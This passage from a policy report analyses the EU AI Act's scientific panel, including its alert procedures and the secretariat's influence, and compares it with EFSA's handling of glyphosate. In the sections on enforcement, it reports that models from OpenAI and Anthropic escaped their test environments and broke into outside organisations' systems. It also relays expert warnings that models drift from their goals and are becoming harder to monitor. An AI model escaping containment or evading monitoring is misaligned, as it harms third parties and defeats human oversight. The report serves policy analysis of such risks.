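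Bazzan and Migliorati reconstructed these events from documents and six interviews, including one with a former chair of the committee. They conclude that the Commission followed technical advice while few people were paying attention, then delayed, blamed the governments and finally moved towards the public's position. They argue that it was not simply chasing votes, because Poland, Romania and Bulgaria, with about 13% of the EU's population, had abstained on the grounds that five years was too short. However, a longer term might have lost the Commission some of its 14 supporters. Politics determined the length of the approval, but the scientific opinions from EFSA and ECHA kept glyphosate legal, since the Commission told the petitioners that it had no basis for proposing a ban.

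EFSA's next assessment was late because of what it called an "unprecedented" number of comments, AFP reported, so the Commission extended the approval by a year. In July 2023 EFSA found no "critical area of concern", its term for a problem that affects every proposed use. But it reported a high long-term risk to wild mammals for 12 of the 23 uses. After the governments deadlocked at both stages, the Commission renewed the approval until December 2033.

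### What happened in court

Environmental groups can seldom challenge such a renewal directly, but they can ask the Commission for an *internal review* of a measure that may breach environmental law, and sue if it refuses. Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that campaigns to protect bees, used this route against the one-year extension. On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled in its case and two others that such extensions are provisional and exceptional, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether late or incomplete data from the manufacturer caused the delay.

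In September 2026 the foundation sued again because the Commission had not reopened the file. According to Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026), the Commission replied that the ten-year renewal had made a review of the extension unnecessary. In the EU General Court's *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, had already argued that the renewal left the foundation with no interest in the case, but the court ruled for the foundation.

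The ten-year renewal is also before the General Court. The Commission refused to review it in June 2024, as Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice* reported, and several groups sued. The judges heard one of the cases in April 2026 but had not ruled by 30 October, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026).

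A judgment of December 2025 on the insecticide cypermethrin may matter more for scientific advisers. EFSA had identified critical areas of concern, but the Commission renewed the approval anyway. According to *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, a statement by PAN Europe, which brought the case, the Court of Justice required the Commission to explain in detail why it had gone ahead and did not allow it to rely on measures to reduce the harm unless someone had shown them to be realistic. The duty to give reasons can therefore protect an unwelcome opinion, as long as somebody has the right to sue. Internal review covers environmental law, so it would probably not help people who thought the AI Office had ignored a warning about a model.

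### Answering critics or keeping silent

During the controversy, company documents from American lawsuits, known as the Monsanto papers, indicated that Monsanto had ghost-written scientific articles defending its product. EU and American regulators faced much the same accusations, which allowed Rimkutė (2020) to compare their reactions in *Strategic silence or regulatory talk?*, using documents up to the end of 2019 and interviews with officials. Rimkutė hypothesised that an agency with an established reputation can ignore attacks, while a younger one has to answer them.

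EFSA looked into the Monsanto papers and found no sign of improper influence on the EU assessment. It also rejected most of the companies' confidentiality claims and gave the raw data from the industry's cancer studies to people who had requested them. The American scientist Christopher Portier reanalysed those data and reported eight significant tumour increases that neither EFSA nor ECHA had included. The agencies replied that they had considered all the findings adequately. When newspapers reported that BfR had copied passages from the manufacturers' application, EFSA's director called the claims part of "an orchestrated campaign".

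The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also considers glyphosate non-carcinogenic, did not respond directly to any of these attacks. Instead, it carried out a more thorough review than usual, invited more public comment and told manufacturers not to use the cancer warning that California required.

Reputation may not explain this clear contrast. The EPA both assesses pesticides and decides whether to allow them, so it can respond to critics by acting, while EFSA can only publish. The Commission had also asked the EU agencies to answer Portier, so at least one of the four replies was not entirely voluntary.

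### The 2019 transparency reform

The citizens' initiative had also demanded that approvals rest on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The Commission did not go that far, but it proposed a reform of EU food law. Parliament and Council adopted the reform in 2019, and it has applied since March 2021. Companies must now notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable result. EFSA publishes the studies, except for confidential parts, early in its assessment and asks the public whether other relevant evidence exists. In disputed cases the Commission can have EFSA order a study to verify the company's results, but companies still pay for most of the evidence.

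There is little evidence that the reform has raised trust. Opinion polls cannot isolate its effect, partly because the pandemic began after the reform was adopted but before it took effect. Glyphosate is not a fair test either, since the manufacturers applied for the latest renewal before the new rules applied. EFSA notes that it nevertheless published a renewal report of about 11,000 pages, but its critics still went to court.

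The earlier release of raw data better illustrates what openness can do, because it let Portier name eight specific findings that the agencies then had to address. The dispute became better informed but no friendlier. The release made EFSA more accountable, though people who watched experts argue over tumour counts may well have trusted it less.

The reform also leaves the later political stage largely closed. In March 2026 the General Court ruled that the Commission was wrong in 2021 to refuse the environmental group ClientEarth access to documents on pesticide approvals, according to *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026).

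### Which sources of dispute AI shares

Disputes over EFSA's advice come from rival expert bodies, data that is not public, unsettled methods, and conflicts over values that people argue as if they were scientific questions. AI risk assessment has all four problems, but to different degrees.

Rivalry between evaluators is the mildest source of dispute in AI so far. National AI institutes, private evaluators and the developers' own safety teams can all test the same model, but few of them issue official verdicts that contradict one another. The AI Act has no equivalent of EFSA's duty to resolve or explain a divergence, so if more of them do, the AI Office could pick the result it preferred.

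Closed data is a bigger problem for AI than for food. Developers hold the models, the training data and the records of how people use the models. The EU chose publication as its remedy for food in 2019, but publishing evidence about AI can be dangerous in a way that publishing toxicology data rarely is. For example, a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone else design one. Some evidence will therefore have to stay secret, and outsiders will have to trust the people who have seen it.

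Toxicologists have internationally agreed test guidelines and still could not agree on which tumours counted. AI evaluators have much less agreed guidance, but those with access to a model can often repeat a disputed test within days, whereas a cancer study in rats takes about two years. Many disagreements about method could therefore end quickly if developers allowed rival teams to rerun each other's tests.

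More testing will not settle conflicts of values. Many opponents of glyphosate object to industrial farming as a whole, but an approval depends on safety, so they argue about cancer. People who think AI companies are moving too fast, and people who fear that Europe will fall behind, have a similar reason to argue about test scores. The distinction between hazard and risk also applies to AI. A test of whether a model can help with an attack measures a hazard. The risk also depends on who has access, what safeguards are in place and how many people would try. If scientists report only the hazard, both camps will soon cite it as if it were the risk.

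## What can the AI Act's scientific panel do, and what has it done?

EFSA publishes its opinions, so anyone can see when the Commission departs from one. The AI Act's scientific panel sends its most serious warnings to the AI Office through a secure channel, and the rules on those warnings do not require the Office to tell the public what it did with them. The panel does not seem to have sent any in its first six months. It worked less formally, suggesting questions that the AI Office then put to two companies.

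### What the panel is for

*Article 68* of the Act, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, lists the panel's tasks. Members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" while carrying them out.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. The Commission picks the members for most tasks after consulting the panel's chair, and it may name a rapporteur and two contributors. Members can also start an alert, or any other task, on their own initiative at any time. The regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for that work.

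National authorities send their requests for help to the AI Office, which has two weeks to decide whether the help is necessary and proportionate. It must give reasons if it refuses. The Office may not have received many requests. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, found that in March 2026 the Commission listed national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states.

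### A qualified alert from suspicion to outcome

If a panel member discovers that a popular model will help an untrained user take over a water plant's control system, the member can start preparing an alert that day without anyone's permission. *Article 90* of the AI Act allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel does not have to prove the danger, which would often be impossible because the company holds most of the evidence. The alert must give the company's point of contact, the facts and the panel's reasons.

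Under the regulation, a simple majority of all the panel's members must approve an alert, which means 31 votes in a panel of 60. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against. If only 40 members take part, more than three-quarters of them must approve the alert. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, which normally counts members who do not object as agreeing, so absent members would help the alert pass.

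The panel then sends the alert and its evidence through the AI Office's secure interface. The Office has two weeks to process the alert, counted from the day the alert is complete. If the panel sends the water-plant alert on 1 March and the Office asks for the original test records on 12 March, the alert no longer counts as complete. If the panel delivers the records on 2 April, the Office has until 16 April. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask for more, and it attaches no consequence to a missed deadline.

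If the Office wants to act, it must first inform the AI Board, but the governments' representatives on the Board cannot stop it at this point. The Office can then begin with a request for information. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documents that companies are obliged to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying.

The AI Office can also test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must consult the Board before it starts an evaluation, and an alert about a concrete risk is a particular reason to start one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model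 learns in training) and the machines that run it. This can include every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and more. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did.

The Commission can hire outside experts for these evaluations. It normally has to issue an open call or run a tender, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A member appointed this way would see far more of a model than the panel could through its own procedures, but would be working for the Commission and would have to give up any panel task that the appointment might compromise.

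As a last step, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a company comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Companies can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

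In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and at least a prima facie case that the company has broken the law. Whenever the Office launches a measure after an alert, the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on it.

### Closing an alert without an explanation

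The AI Office can also decide to take no measures, in which case it must close the alert. The article on closing alerts does not require the Office to give the panel reasons, tell the AI Board or publish anything. Elsewhere in the same regulation, however, the European Commission committed the Office to giving reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for help or the panel's request for company information.

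Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the panel, but it is not required to. The Act's preamble suggests that legislators expected more. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, the panel can issue alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but a recital explains a law and does not create duties of its own.

There are some good reasons for leaving the Office this freedom. Two weeks is a short time to write a scientific reply, and a detailed one might reveal a company's secrets or show attackers where a model is weak. These reasons support a short or confidential explanation, but they don't justify giving the panel none. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions, and the panel could argue that closing an alert is such a decision. No court seems to have considered this argument.

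If Majone is right that an adviser's power depends on publicity, the panel is weak because it has few ways to go public. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where that would disclose business secrets or the EU's "strategic interests", but the list of what it must publish does not mention alerts. Hearings may be more useful. If three members ask, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise a hearing with stakeholders to gather evidence for an alert or another task. The public must be able to see who took part and what the hearing concluded. The regulation does not subject these hearings to the AI Office's test of necessity.

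### Asking a company for information

If the panel wants to see a company's own test results before voting on an alert, it cannot demand them itself, but it can ask the Commission to send the company a request for information. This procedure has more obstacles than the one for alerts.

A rapporteur must make the request, with the authorisation of at least one-third of the members (20 of 60). That is fewer than the 31 needed for an alert, but the panel does not choose its own rapporteurs. Under one article of the regulation, the Commission appoints them in consultation with the chair, while another article refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat. Members who start an alert on their own initiative may therefore be unable to request the evidence unless the Commission or the secretariat appoints one of them as rapporteur.

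The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do its task without the information and is asking for no more than it needs. That is difficult for someone who does not know what the company has. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. As with alerts, the two weeks start only once the request is complete. If the Office refuses, it must explain why. If it agrees, it "may" prepare a decision and the Commission "may" send the request, so even a fully justified request might not be sent. The Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on these requests and its decisions, so governments could notice a pattern of refusals, though they might never hear of a closed alert.

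Only the rapporteur and the two contributors can read what the company sends, and they have access for a limited time through a secure system. The rapporteur must first describe how the team will protect the material and promise to use it only for the stated purpose. The AI Office can still deny access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

This restriction complicates the vote on an alert. If the three readers conclude that a model is dangerous, at least 28 colleagues who have not seen the documents must vote with them. Those colleagues can hear the readers' conclusions but cannot check them against the documents. An alert based on company secrets therefore depends on other panel members trusting the three readers' judgment.

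| Procedure | What the AI Office or Commission can do | Must it give the panel reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Ask for more information, so that the two weeks start later | Not stated |
| Alert | Close it without taking measures | Not stated |
| Information request | Appoint no rapporteur | Not stated |
| Information request | Ask for more information, so that the two weeks start later | Not stated |
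| Information request | Refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate | Yes |
| Information request | Decline to send it although it passed the test | Not stated |
| Information request | Deny access to the company's answer on security grounds | Not stated |

### A dangerous model below the compute threshold

The 10^25 threshold is a presumption, and some models below it may be as capable as those above it. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters (a model's weights) and by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens:

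6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24

The result is 28% below the threshold. A company whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but this company has no such duty on the basis of computation alone, and may never have tested the model for systemic risks. Panel members might still find the model as good at hacking as the largest models when it can use software tools and make many attempts. The threshold doesn't reflect this ability because it measures only the computation used in training, and the extra attempts use computation afterwards.

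Under *Article 51*, a model is classed as having systemic risk if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission says it can consider capability tests and access to tools when making that decision. The panel's findings would fit these criteria well.

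The panel would be wise to base its alert on both grounds in Article 90. The second, that a model meets the conditions for the class, seems intended for this case. Yet the European Commission's *Article 52*, on designating models, mentions only alerts on the first ground, a concrete risk. This may be a drafting slip, like the one in Article 91, which places the panel's tasks in the second paragraph of Article 68 when they are in the third. The omission may do little harm, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but a company challenging its designation in court would probably raise it.

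Even if 35 members approve the alert and the AI Office takes it seriously, the Office has weaker powers here than it would over a larger model, because Article 92 allows systemic-risk evaluations only of models already in the systemic-risk class. For any other model, the Office can evaluate only whether the company is meeting its existing duties, and only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It could ask the company for test results, but the company may have none, in which case the panel's own tests could be the best evidence available.

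If the Commission designates the model, it puts the model on a public list, and the company takes on the heavier duties of the systemic-risk class. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission does not designate the model, the AI Office closes the alert and the company's duties stay the same.

The panel could have the most influence over models below the threshold. Companies are supposed to report models above it, so the AI Office should already know about those, but a model below it might come to the Office's attention only through an alert from the panel. In the autumn of 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to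 be able to check such claims, including those about computation.

### The year in which nobody could send an alert

The Commission once planned a much larger role for the panel's alerts. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission would not have its full enforcement powers until August 2026. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts to monitor models in the meantime. Bertuzzi described the arrangement as key to persuading companies to adopt a voluntary code of practice before fines became possible.

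The panel did not yet exist. The European Commission had announced its search for 60 members on 16 June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and applications closed on 14 September. It appointed the members more than eight months later, on 1 June 2026, when ten of the twelve months had passed. Anyone who had judged the panel's importance from the July 2025 plans would have credited it with oversight that never took place. The plan may still have been useful to the Commission, since the prospect of expert warnings could impress companies before there were any experts. Boswell would call that a legitimising use of expertise.

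### Did the panel change the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic?

The AI Office took its first enforcement step without any publicly known contribution from the panel. In late August 2026, the office sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitored the use of released models. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

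Virkkunen attended the panel's special meeting on 9 October. The agenda, according to the European Commission, covered incidents in which companies had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises, the panel's experts warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their intended goals.

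On the same day, Virkkunen said the existing Act was perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The experts' worries evidently did not lead to an immediate call for new legislation, though there is no sign that the panel had asked for any.

The panel's clearest achievement so far is the set of questions it then contributed to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The full text of the requests is not public, but officials have described their subjects, which allows a rough comparison of what the Office asked before and after the meeting.

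In its August requests, the Commission asked whether models ran in environments that they could not break out of, according to Virkkunen's remarks to the panel, as reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to press reporting that Uuk relays.

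Any competent investigator would ask the first three questions after a model had escaped, but the fourth looks more like a contribution from the panel. The ability to monitor models was on the agenda on 9 October, and it does not appear in the public descriptions of the August requests, which covered monitoring how customers use a model. But this is weak evidence of influence, because officials may have put the subject on the agenda out of existing concern, and they could read the same reports as the scientists.

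The Commission has not explained how the panel's questions got into the AI Office's requests. If the panel used the formal procedure, at least 20 members backed a rapporteur, and three people should be able to read the answers. The Commission's wording, that the panel "contributed questions" to the requests, suggests instead that the Office took suggestions for its own requests. That route is faster and needs no vote, but the regulation then gives no panel member a right to see the replies.

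### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, because the companies were still testing the models. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat a model as in service because it had escaped.

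According to Bot Mutiny, an unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports a different argument that people familiar with the case gave Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

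Scannell's reading seems closer to the text, since the Act's definition excludes models still in research and development. The virus comparison does not overcome that exclusion, because a model that breaks into someone's computer has not reached the market in the ordinary sense. The argument about risk assessment is more promising, because both companies also sell powerful models in the EU and must assess those models' risks. An escape during testing might be evidence that a company assesses risks badly, even if the Act does not cover the escaped model.

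The panel cannot settle the legal question, but the answer affects which models it can issue alerts about. Article 90 allows alerts about general-purpose AI models as the Act defines them. On the strict reading, the panel could not validly issue an alert about a model that a company was still testing, however alarming its behaviour. Yet loss of control and recursive self-improvement, two of the subjects of the special meeting, are likely to appear first inside companies. The panel can help establish the facts, for example by judging whether an escaped model was essentially the same as one already on sale. If it was, the company would find it much harder to invoke the research exemption.

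### From the November meeting to the companies' replies

The panel first met in person on 23 November. According to the European Commission, the AI Office described its enforcement actions and the priorities for which it needed scientific input, and invited members to propose topics to discuss with it. The members also discussed the scope of the panel's first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nearly six months after their appointment, they were therefore still planning most of their work, with the AI Office having a large say in the plan, so it is too early to judge the panel by its scientific output.

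Stanciuc reports that by 6 December both companies had replied and the Commission was assessing their answers. The replies are not public. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission has announced no qualified alert. Its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert or published opinion, and neither does its account of the 23 November meeting.

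The panel may have influence even though it has issued no alerts. Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission investigate on its own initiative, and it was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, so an alert about their models would have added little. An alert would matter more for a company that the AI Office was not watching. Members may also be holding back because they doubt they could find 31 votes or fear that the Office would close their first alert. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

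If the Commission does open proceedings, it might well have done so without the panel. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents themselves, the press had covered them widely, and the open letter to EU leaders called for every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. A harder test of the panel's influence would be a case in which it wanted an investigation and the AI Office did not, but no such disagreement has become public.

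The proceedings may not reveal much about the scientists' role either. Under the European Commission's July 2026 regulation, a company facing a fine can see the documents the Commission cites against it, with confidential passages removed. Its right to see the rest of the file excludes the panel's correspondence and internal documents. Members can therefore advise the AI Office without worrying that a company's lawyers will read their drafts, but those drafts are also the best evidence of whether their advice changed anything.

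## How much do secretariats decide?

Most members of the scientific panel have jobs elsewhere, so officials do much of its work between meetings. They prepare papers, check members' outside interests, pass on requests from national authorities and keep the records. These tasks give officials chances to influence the panel's conclusions, but not the power to decide them. Political scientists have studied such staff most closely in environmental treaties, where a small permanent secretariat serves large meetings of governments.

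### Where staff get their influence

Biermann and Siebenhüner (2009), in *Managers of Global Change*, compared nine international environmental bureaucracies, including parts of the World Bank and the secretariats of several treaties. They found that staff could change what governments knew and believed, shape negotiations, and help countries carry out what they had agreed. Their success depended heavily on the staff's attitudes and on their leaders, according to Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024), in *Introduction*. Size seems to have mattered less. Biermann, in *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene*, recalls that the secretariat of the ozone treaties was tiny but its civil servants were powerful.

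Staff can influence a decision early by framing the question. Dry land that loses its fertility could be treated as a farming, poverty or climate problem. The secretariat of the UN desertification convention kept the word "desertification" in use, and Biermann thinks the concept would have been less prominent without its staff. The word matters because it describes a single global problem, which is easier to match with a treaty and a budget. An AI regulator also chooses how to frame its questions. If it asks scientists whether a model can evade monitoring, it will get a different opinion than if it asks whether the company's monitoring is good enough.

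Choosing the rapporteur is another way to influence a panel's advice, but it has been studied less. The best evidence in the EU is still the BSE affair, in which British experts chaired the working group on a British epidemic. The group's advice tended to match the British government's view, without anyone needing to instruct the experts. Two equally qualified AI researchers may disagree about how to test for loss of control, so choosing one of them as rapporteur partly determines what the first draft says.

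Staff also control files and timing, because most information passes through them. A 1994 study of American health policy by the sociologists Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould found that organisations had more influence if they linked others who did not talk to each other directly. Researchers have since mapped such links around treaty secretariats. One team used Twitter data from 2009 to 2014 and found the UN climate secretariat at the centre of discussions about education in the climate talks. This is weak evidence of influence, since an organisation can be central just by passing on messages, but it does show that the secretariat was well placed to decide who heard what and when.

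The evidence on drafting is better. Governments have traditionally let the secretariat of the UN biodiversity convention draft the decisions they adopt at their conferences. Jörgens and colleagues report Bernd Siebenhüner's finding that governments usually amended or rewrote the secretariat's drafts on contested subjects but often passed its more technical proposals with minor changes. Some of those technical proposals may have passed because staff had correctly guessed what governments wanted. But where few delegates had firm views, governments often adopted the secretariat's wording.

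Secretariat staff also stay longer than the people they serve. The political scientist Sikina Jinnah found that nearly all the methods governments used to manage the biodiversity convention's overlaps with other treaties went back to one document, which the secretariat wrote in 1995. Delegates who arrived years later inherited these methods and might not have realised that there had been alternatives. The AI panel's members serve two-year terms, so most of the people who remember why the panel preferred a certain test could soon be officials.

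### The case that staff mostly serve

Rosemary Sandford expressed an older view in 1994 when she wrote that secretariats exist to service the parties to a treaty. Many scholars still expect staff to have only as much freedom as governments leave them. On this account, the biodiversity secretariat's technical drafts passed because governments did not care enough to object. Lawrence Finkelstein observed in 1974 that international organisations have more autonomy on matters that powerful members find unimportant.

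Funding gives governments one means of control. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has depended on 17 countries for 95% of its income, and the United States alone contributed 39% until 2017. At IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, four countries supply 77% of the secretariat's income. Biermann notes that the donors set no conditions on the scientists' findings, but wonders what would happen if an assessment strongly contradicted the donors' interests.

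The climate secretariat shows how much a secretariat's freedom to act can change. Per-Olof Busch concluded in 2009 that formal and informal rules kept it in a "straitjacket" that prevented it from taking any initiative of its own. After that year's Copenhagen summit failed, its staff began working openly with cities, companies and campaign groups to put pressure on the negotiations. In Biermann's account, governments allowed this because they had lost collective leadership. The servant view therefore describes the early period well but the later one badly, though governments could presumably have taken the freedom back.

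The desertification secretariat is harder for sceptics to explain. Steffen Bauer found that it was pivotal in creating a permanent committee to review how countries implemented the convention, although most donor countries had not wanted one. Staff who merely served the strongest governments would not have done that. Such cases are scarce, partly because secretariats hide their preferences or present them as somebody else's. An official of the EU Council's secretariat told a researcher that the secretariat "n'existe pas" (does not exist). Because secretariats are so discreet, researchers may miss their influence or be tempted to assume influence that isn't there.

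If someone else controls the EU's secretariats, as sceptics argue, the Commission is the more plausible candidate. In *Situating EU Agencies in the Political-Administrative Space*, Egeberg, Trondal and Vestlund (2014) argue that EU agencies may have become parts of the portfolios of Commission departments, although they are legally separate. Senior agency officials report that the Commission is by far their most important partner, and that they also deal closely with national agencies, partly bypassing national ministries. A department that can draw in a legally separate agency should find it easier to direct its own staff.

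Where officials work affects whom they listen to. Egeberg and Trondal (2009) used surveys of Norwegian officials from three points over two decades and found that those in agencies paid significantly less attention to signals from politicians than those in ministries did. The difference remained after they controlled for officials' rank, their tasks and the political sensitivity of their field. The surveys rely on self-reports, and Norwegian ministries differ from Commission departments. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that a secretariat inside the Commission will pay more attention to a commissioner's wishes than one in an agency.

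### The AI panel's secretariat

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science department, jointly provide the panel's secretariat. The JRC does not enforce the AI Act, and it reports to a different commissioner from the AI Office. It houses the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose specialists help the Commission police large online platforms, so it has experience of turning technical analysis into evidence for regulators. The regulation that set up the panel does not divide the secretariat's work between the two, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether the JRC acts as a scientific check on the AI Office or mainly supplies extra staff.

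The secretariat has more control than its name suggests. It identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest, which can keep a member off a file. It monitors whether members carry out the tasks that the AI Office requests. It also proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them, both at first and at every review. It could therefore block a rule requiring the panel to announce every alert it sends, even if members wanted it. Members have a veto too, since the rules need a majority of the panel.

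The Commission holds most of the remaining powers over the panel. Besides choosing rapporteurs, it formally appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and decides on renewals. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or fails to declare an interest. The Office is also the main recipient of the panel's advice, so the officials who help to organise a warning may be colleagues of those who must decide whether to act on it.

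There is a good case for this closeness, because scientists who do not know what a regulator is about to decide often answer the wrong question or answer too late. Staff who work beside the investigators can tell the panel which test results are in dispute and when a decision is due. They can also explain the panel's opinions to colleagues who have no time to read them in full. The panel's questions reached OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks, whereas EFSA spent almost three years on bisphenol A. A list of questions takes far less work than a full risk assessment, but an outside agency might still have needed weeks to agree on the terms of the request.

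The Commission decides which panel members get second terms and paid work as rapporteurs, so members may learn which topics its officials welcome and propose those. The most awkward alert to raise would be about a danger that the AI Office had already examined and dismissed, because the panel would have to send it to that same Office.

Fernandez and Gould found that government bodies gained influence as go-betweens only if they avoided taking sides on policy. The AI Office cannot avoid this, because it has to decide whether companies have broken the law. Its leadership also has industrial aims. The Office runs a separate Expert Forum on advanced AI, whose members come from European developers, investors, academia and think tanks. The experts urged that advanced AI become a political priority, and the Office will group their recommendations by priority, according to the European Commission's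 *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. Grouping recommendations is a routine secretarial task, but it also lets the Office decide which ones get attention. If the scientific panel issued a warning, the Office would receive it while hearing from other experts that Europe must build advanced models faster.

### How EMA and EFSA do it

EMA and EFSA also give their staff a good deal of control over expert work. The main difference is that those staff do not work for the institution that makes the final decision.

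| | AI Act's scientific panel | EMA's committee (CHMP) | EFSA's panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat's employer | Commission | EMA | EFSA |
| Who appoints members | Commission | Mainly member states | EFSA's management board |
| Who chooses the chair | Commission, on the panel's recommendation | The committee | The panel |
| Who sets the rules of procedure | The panel, with the secretariat's agreement | The committee, after favourable opinions from the Commission and EMA's management board | EFSA, through its internal rules |

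The Commission has a say over the CHMP's rules of procedure, as it does over the AI panel's. The two bodies differ more in how rapporteurs are chosen and supported. The CHMP appoints its own from among its members, most of whom are backed by a national agency, while the AI panel's members depend on the Commission for the role and largely on its staff for support.

EMA and EFSA also depend on the Commission, which helps to set their budgets and sits on their management boards. *Differentiating Agency Independence*, a survey of EMA's management board, distinguishes legal, financial, administrative and decision-making independence, and an agency can have one kind without the others. EMA, for example, is a separate legal body but cannot authorise a medicine. The AI panel has almost only decision-making independence. Its members may reach their own conclusions, but the panel has no legal personality,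 budget or staff.

The scientific committees that the Commission itself runs, for example on cosmetics safety, are a closer comparison. Officials may attend their meetings to clarify points or provide information, but under the committees' rules of procedure they "shall not seek to influence the outcome of discussions", as the European Commission explains. EFSA's founding law contains much the same rule. The regulation on the AI panel has no equivalent in its chapter on how the panel operates. Its article on independence bars members from working for AI companies but does not cover pressure from officials, although the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone. The panel's rules of procedure would be a natural place for a rule that binds officials.

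The Commission may be moving away from in-house committees in other fields. In July 2025 it proposed transferring its committee on consumer safety to the European Chemicals Agency, according to a position paper by the German chemical industry association VCI. The Commission has not proposed anything similar for AI.

### How many people does the AI Office have?

The AI Office had trouble filling senior scientific posts from the start. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that, more than 100 days into its existence, the Office had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. Both posts were still vacant in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December.

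Transformer, a publication about AI policy, found several causes. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn millions. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the Office faced pressure to balance nationalities. It had still attracted some strong specialists, including people from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, but at least two of its staff had moved in the other direction that year.

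The British institute had about 250 employees, some 90 of them technical, and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. The comparison slightly favours the institute, because it has no law to enforce and can concentrate on research. It still suggests that governments can hire AI specialists quickly if they loosen the usual civil service rules.

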